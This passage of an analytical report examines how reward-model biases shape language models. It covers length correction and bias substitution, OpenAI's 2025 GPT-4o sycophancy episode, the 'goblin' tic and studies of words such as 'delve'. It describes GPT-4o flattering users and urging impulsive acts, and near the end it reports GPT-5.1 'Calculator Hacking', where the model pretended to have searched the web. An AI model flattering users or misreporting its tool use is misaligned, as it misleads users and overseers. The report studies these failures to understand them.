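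$$P(\text{model } m \text{ wins on prompt } x)=\sigma\big(a_m+b_x+c\,\Delta\text{length}\big)$$

The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the difference in length set to zero. If a model wins 60 per cent of comparisons and length contributes 0.3 to its log-odds, its corrected win rate is about 53 per cent.

*RainbowPO* reports that this correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena ranks models by users' votes, so much of what the correction removed was probably a bias toward longer answers that GPT-4 had and users didn't share.

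The length-controlled win rate corrects only for length. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, three rounds of DPO tripled this win rate while bold text and lists became more common. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 3.6 points, but results on harder mathematics and on programming hardly changed. The higher win rate may partly reflect better answers and partly GPT-4's bias towards formatted ones.

### When a penalty moves the problem

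Zhang and colleagues also tested a reward model that other researchers had retrained to remove several known biases, but not format bias. It gave the bold version the higher score in 77.5 per cent of comparisons, down from 95.5 per cent for its predecessor, but gave the list version the higher score in 84 per cent, up from 68.5 per cent.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that side effects like this are a general risk of correcting one bias at a time. A learned reward usually depends on several surface features, such as length, confidence and flattery, which correlate with one another and with quality. Removing one from the reward leaves the policy just as strongly optimised for the rest. Lamparth and colleagues call it *bias substitution* when the correction shifts another unwanted feature and true quality does not improve.

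One study trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. It subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four policies at each value.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
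| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or factual accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the damage.

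It is less clear how it did so. Lamparth and colleagues say that optimisation moved from length to confidence, because reward models tend to score confident answers higher. But hedging and working towards an answer both take words, so a policy trained to be brief might drop both. It would then sound more confident and get more facts wrong even if the reward model did not favour confident answers. The 15-percentage-point fall in accuracy is also much larger than the rise in stated confidence. A run with a second penalty, on confidence, could help to distinguish the two explanations.

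### Why a fixed set of answers cannot settle it

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, often written by other models. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set alone can always predict whether the correction will succeed, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it.

Their proof uses a simple model in which an answer has three numerical features, length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length. In the fixed test set, the features are independent and normally distributed. In the reference policy's own answers, they may be correlated. For normally distributed features, the exact solution leaves the correlations unchanged and shifts each average by its covariance with the reward, divided by β (a special case of the covariance formula for sycophancy).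 Removing length from the reward therefore changes the averages by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}}=-\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta},\qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}}=-\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

where $\rho_{LC}$ and $\rho_{LQ}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality in the reference policy's answers. At β = 0.5, four reference policies give four outcomes, in units of standard deviations:

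| $\rho_{LC}$ | $\rho_{LQ}$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | +1 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +1 | −0.2 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | Overcorrection |

Every row has the same reward model, correction and test set, so every test score is the same. In the last row, long answers really were better, so the correction removed useful information.

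The paper uses a correlation of +0.5 in the two middle rows, which makes confidence fall. The table here uses −0.5, which makes confidence rise, as it did in the experiment, and the proof works equally well with that value. The paper's definition counts any change in another unwanted feature as a shift, even an improvement, so some of its "substitutions" are less worrying than the name suggests.

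The result also depends on the test answers coming from a source other than the policy. If they come from the reference policy and β is known, a developer can estimate the outcome by reweighting them with the exact solution. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

They found a practical example in a published method that adjusts rewards to remove their correlation with length. Across all of AlpacaEval's answers, the method reduced the average strength of that correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-*n* compares only answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison four of the five reward models scored shorter answers higher after the adjustment, three of them with a stronger correlation than before. On GSM8K, all five scored longer answers higher.

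Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend testing a correction on the answers that the optimised policy produces. A developer would use best-of-*n* or a short reinforcement learning run with both the original and the corrected reward, and compare the answers' correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. They advise repeating this with at least two unrelated reference policies, since the table's four outcomes differ only in the reference policy. Developers should also report whether the correction changed the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on training as halving β, even though it leaves all rankings unchanged.

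None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve showed an improvement on the trained policy's answers but did not track the other features. The recommended measurements would fill that gap only for the features on the developer's list, and they need some measure of true quality. Factual accuracy can serve as that measure for trivia questions, but tone and layout have no equivalent.

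### Users who want longer or more structured answers

Some users want detail, and numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, so a preference for length or lists is not necessarily an error. Singhal and colleagues accept that length can be a legitimate goal because longer answers may contain more information.

Their experiments partly separate the two. The longest of eight answers won consistently only on Stack, which suggests that the judges did not simply want length. The balanced reward model for Stack also produced answers that were shorter and more often preferred, which suggests that much of the extra length under ordinary PPO did not make the judges prefer the answers. The judges in both tests were AI models, however, so this is indirect evidence about users.

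The paired tests by Zhang and colleagues isolate the effect of format by holding the content fixed. They treat 50 per cent as the ideal result, but a reader could reasonably find the version with a list clearer. Their examples of reversed preferences are stronger evidence of bias. In one, GPT-4 ranked a fuller answer above a plainer one, then reversed its ranking when the plainer answer gained bold text and a numbered list. The formatting outweighed the difference in content reflected in the first ranking.

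Neither team asked users how long an answer they wanted or whether they wanted a list. Even if developers knew what users wanted, training could still exaggerate the majority's preference, as it does on other questions that divide users, and those who wanted a paragraph might hardly ever get one.

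## Two faults in ChatGPT: flattery in 2025 and goblins in 2025 and 2026

Developers of commercial chatbots change many things at once, whereas researchers running an experiment can change one reward and keep everything else fixed. Developers also rarely explain in public what went wrong. OpenAI has publicly explained two faults in ChatGPT, the first in 2025 after an update made it flatter its users and the second in 2026 after it had begun to mention goblins. Both explanations rely on internal data, and no outsider has published a check of them.

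### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them. Reinforcement learning used several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers.

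The update of 25 April 2025 added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used its memory of earlier conversations. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports this exchange. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the investigation.

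OpenAI considers the thumbs data often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It does not say what the primary reward measured or how much weight each reward had.

Rewards add up, so a new one can outweigh an old one that has not changed. Suppose that the primary reward scores candid answers 0.2 points above flattering ones, and that each of three changes to the training shifts this difference by 0.1 points towards flattery. If the reference policy flatters users 10 per cent of the time and β = 0.1, the exact solution gives these invented results:

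| Changes included | Advantage of flattering answers | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | 1.5% |
| Any one | −0.1 | 3.9% |
| Any two | 0 | 10% |
| All three | +0.1 | 23.2% |

A team that tested each change alone would see flattery rise by 2.4 percentage points each time, and might expect a rate of about 9 per cent from all three together. The combined model flatters far more often than that, because each change multiplies the odds of flattery. This may be how changes that each looked beneficial could together make ChatGPT sycophantic, as OpenAI thinks they did. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

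Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are rating answers to their own prompts, the condition under which Shapira and colleagues expect rewards to favour sycophancy most. They also see only one answer, so someone who reads lavish praise of a business plan cannot compare it with a candid assessment, and may not find out for months whether the praise was deserved. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback.

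It is unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's longer account, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company seemed to be using the data this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. But OpenAI's shorter statement describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of how the company shapes its models. Perhaps OpenAI had used the data before, but not as a separate reward.

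### Good results and a bad feeling

OpenAI's tests of the update before launch included *offline evaluations*, in which the model answered fixed sets of questions on mathematics, programming, chat and personality. The results generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although the company's guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

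OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Four employees told the New York Times that these users preferred the answers of the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

The warning came from expert testers whose job was to talk to the model and judge how it felt to use, a process OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says that sycophancy was not explicitly on their list and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to employees' accounts reported by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going, and opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss its sycophancy.

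OpenAI then had to choose between positive measurements and the testers' impressions. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and has since called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal a fault in the new reward, because OpenAI had trained the model to win users' immediate approval and then tested it by the same standard. The measures that OpenAI lists for its A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, users' choices between two answers, and how much they use the product. Eisenstein and colleagues had found a similar weakness in evaluators trained on the same comparisons as the reward model.

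Several things could explain why the public complained about a model that test users had preferred. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and nobody has published the average user's opinion after the launch. Flattery that is pleasant in one conversation may also become tiresome after twenty. And people who enjoy praise for their own ideas can still find the same praise absurd when somebody else receives it.

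### The rollback

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt (ChatGPT's standing instruction) to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

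The company then changed how it approves launches. It would treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence against the model was only qualitative. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known faults. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but did not explain how it would measure this.

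The April reward cannot explain all of the flattery. OpenAI describes the restored version as more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Altman's criticism covered the last couple of updates, including the late-March one that the company had just restored. In March, company leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If OpenAI is right that the thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have made the March version sycophantic.

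The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Its reporters describe ChatGPT as agreeing with people too readily throughout the spring and summer, and the April update was live for only a few days, so these cases are not evidence about that update in particular. In August, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. OpenAI still had a commercial reason to please users, and by October employees were reading an internal memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

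### A taste for goblins

The other fault was harmless and much harder to trace. OpenAI described it in *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines as recurrent expressions that have little to do with what the situation calls for. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to count those words too. OpenAI reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

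The company did not find this alarming until GPT-5.4 mentioned such creatures even more often. A new analysis showed that they were especially common among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. The system prompt for this personality asked for an enthusiastic and playful mentor who acknowledged the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore far higher than under the other settings:

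$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

An instruction to be playful might lead a model to mention goblins even without any special training. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its programming tool, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning, comparing those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

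The company does not say how many datasets it examined. The smallest number that gives 76.2 per cent is 21, with a higher score in 16 of them. A dataset counts towards this percentage even if the difference in score was tiny, so the percentage measures how often the reward favoured creatures but not how strongly.

The comparison also cannot show that the word itself caused the higher score. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing only "goblin" with "bug" and scoring the answer again, as Zhang and colleagues did with formatting. If the score hardly changed, the reward would have encouraged only a style in which goblins happened to be common.

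### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of all mentions of goblins appeared in answers written without it. When the company tracked these mentions during training, it found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. This can happen because the same network produces all the answers, so training that makes a word more probable under one prompt can make it more probable under others.

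Goblin mentions can grow by the same proportion in every personality even if one mentions goblins far more often than the others. If Nerdy mentions goblins in 78 of every 10,000 answers and the other personalities in one, and both rates triple, Nerdy reaches 234 and the others reach three. Nerdy still produces most of the mentions, but users who never selected it see three times as many as before.

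OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through the training data. A reward encourages a playful style, and some of the answers that score well contain a tic, so the model produces the tic more often. Developers then use some of its answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model trained on these examples even more likely to produce the tic. The company searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, but most mentions of frogs were relevant to the answer.

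The exact solution shows why such a loop can be powerful. Suppose that the answers of each trained policy become the fine-tuning data for the next reference policy, that fine-tuning reproduces them perfectly, and that the reward and β stay the same. After $k$ rounds,

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so $k$ rounds have the same effect as a single round at $\beta/k$. The KL penalty does not prevent this, because in each round it measures only the distance from the latest reference policy. If an answer with a goblin scores 0.1 points more than one without, and goblins start in one answer in 10,000, then at β = 0.1 they appear in 2.7, 7.4, 20 and 54 answers in 10,000 after one, two, three and four rounds.

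A model fine-tuned to imitate a representative sample of old answers will use a tic as often as those answers do. The tic becomes more common only if a reward keeps encouraging it or developers select answers that contain it unusually often, for example by keeping only those with high scores. Fine-tuning on old answers can still preserve a tic after its original cause has gone.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins fell. The company also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy, even though OpenAI never offered Nerdy with the newer model.

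Employees noticed this at once when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction against it. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbade any mention of goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Outsiders found the instruction before OpenAI had explained it, and Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reproduces a post about it from the day before OpenAI's account appeared. Users had also noticed the goblins. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* quotes one who found that the model could not stop calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". Such reports independently confirm the habit, but they are not evidence of its cause.

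### What the goblin figures leave out

OpenAI gives no absolute rates. A rise of 175 per cent could mean that "goblin" went from 4 answers in a million to 11, or from 4 in a thousand to 11. It also does not say how many points a creature word added to the reward, the number that the exponential in the exact solution would amplify.

The account lists several causes without estimating the share of each. The Nerdy prompt could elicit goblins directly, the Nerdy reward made them more common, the habit carried over to other prompts, and the fine-tuning data contained more of them. The drop in March shows only how many mentions disappeared with the personality. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, so later models will not show which measure mattered more. Training one copy of a model with the old reward and clean data, and another with the new reward and the old data, would separate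 the two effects, but would be expensive for such a minor fault.

OpenAI also does not explain why its reward scored creature words higher, or say who or what produced the scores. People judging how nerdy the answers were may have liked the goblins, or an AI judge may have treated whimsical creatures as a sign of nerdiness.

### Real approval and an accidental preference

The users in the A/B test did like the flattering model, so the thumbs reward for GPT-4o reflected a real preference. Predicting their clicks more accurately would not have made the model more candid. OpenAI had to reduce the influence of immediate approval, or ask for a different kind of judgement. In this report's terms, the flattery looks mainly like bias amplification, although it counts as over-optimisation if the true reward is what serves users in the long run.

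Nobody wanted the Nerdy reward to favour mentions of goblins, so the error here was in the proxy, and the obvious remedy was to correct the reward. But nobody has shown that answers got worse as these mentions became more common, which would be the usual sign of over-optimisation. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be charming. The habit became a problem only through repetition across answers, which a judge who sees one answer at a time cannot notice.

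OpenAI removed the April update within days, because the flattery was conspicuous and the company had an earlier version to restore. Mentions of goblins persisted for at least five months and through several models. A rare word affects few conversations, so it takes longer to notice, and by then examples of it may already be in the next model's training data.

### "Delve" and the labellers' vocabulary

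The goblins are unusual among ChatGPT's verbal tics because the developer examined its own training to explain them. Outsiders have had to infer the cause of better-known tics, such as the word "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts of biomedical papers for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 without any obvious reason. They kept the 21 that ChatGPT-3.5 also used significantly more than people did. "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

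Juzek and Ward then looked for the source of these words and found that they were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and other likely training texts than in ChatGPT's abstracts. Training on such texts alone therefore probably does not explain why ChatGPT used them so often. A collection of texts from different varieties of English also did not support some people's suggestion that ChatGPT's use of "delve" came from the English of African labellers.

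A comparison of two versions of Llama 2 was more suggestive. ChatGPT's abstracts were much more predictable to the chat version, which Meta had trained on demonstrations and human feedback, than to the base version, but many features of the abstracts besides their vocabulary could explain this. When 201 people in India compared abstracts with and without the overused words, they showed no significant preference overall, and they disliked abstracts that began with "delve". The researchers suspect that these participants had learned to associate the word with AI. They left open whether RLHF was responsible, although some later papers, such as *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), report that they concluded it was.

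A larger study, Juzek and Ward's *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), compared how two versions of Llama 3.2 continued 9,853 abstracts. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the version with instruction tuning and DPO used it 51.4 times. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. To test whether labellers would favour such words, the researchers made 30 pairs of abstracts similar in content and length, one with many of the words and the other with few. They recruited 400 people from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere that resemble those where companies often hire labellers.

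Juzek and Ward excluded careless participants, which left 4,039 ratings, about half of the total. People chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4 per cent of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but they tested its result against zero instead of the 50 per cent expected by chance. From the numbers they give, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. The preference may be real, but it is only 1.5 standard errors above chance, which is weaker evidence than they report.

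If people do have this preference, training could amplify it considerably. A split of 52.4 to 47.6 corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. At β = 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the favoured abstract by 2.6, and at β = 0.01 by nearly 15,000. The 84-fold rise in "nuanced" would require a β of about 0.02. But the reward difference came from whole groups of words, so a single word should have had a smaller effect.

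"Nuanced" also fits the theory poorly. It rose more than any other word, yet participants chose the abstract with more of the suspected words only 46.6 per cent of the time when that abstract contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. Participants may have become wary of the word, as they apparently had of "delve", while the labellers who influenced Llama were not. The researchers had not planned this comparison and say that it needs more data.

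Supervised fine-tuning may also cause models to overuse certain words. The instruction-tuned Llama had been through this stage too, but Juzek and Ward set this explanation aside because nobody had shown that supervised fine-tuning has this effect. OpenAI has since found mentions of goblins in its own fine-tuning data, so demonstrations can contain a verbal habit. If an earlier model wrote the demonstrations, human preferences might have created the habit several models ago.

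Research on sentence patterns also leaves the cause open. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues that RLHF is probably the decisive cause of the overuse of constructions such as "not X but Y", but calls this an inference because it did not compare models before and after RLHF. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a similar construction in Mandarin. Commercial models used it between 2.38 and 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.942 times in human writing. Ten of twelve open models used it less than 0.5 times. The twelve included versions trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so neither method necessarily produces the overuse, and the particular data and rewards must matter.

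There is better evidence that preference training makes different models choose similar words. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared successive versions of two open model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. During preference training, the models' answers became more alike in meaning and shared more vocabulary, while some differences in form grew and others shrank. This could help explain why people recognise the same vocabulary in chatbots from different companies, but it does not show that labellers favour any particular word.

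### Later reports

A forum user, Jayjader, quotes OpenAI's description of another accidental reward, in GPT-5.1. A bug in training rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and the model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI called this "Calculator Hacking" and reported that it made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour at deployment. Like the Nerdy reward, the bug did not reflect anything users had asked for, but pretending to have searched is a more serious fault than mentioning goblins.

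Other developers have found tics before releasing a model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how words such as "wait" and "hmm", which are common in models' reasoning, also appeared in ordinary answers. The developers reduced the reward for correct answers that contained many of these words, except where the model was supposed to show its reasoning. Near the end of training, the average answer to a mathematics problem contained 0.6 such words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The rate per 1,000 characters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.21, so much of the improvement came from answers being less than a third as long. OpenAI's account of the goblins includes no figures that would allow the same check.

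Users still report new habits in ChatGPT, such as the unexpected swearing described in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately*. Some also still complain about flattery. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, some users say the flattery is as bad as ever. The journalist's own five informal tests suggested otherwise, but they cannot settle the matter. A comparison with GPT-4o on the same prompts would be more informative, particularly if the judges were not the people whose ideas ChatGPT was praising.
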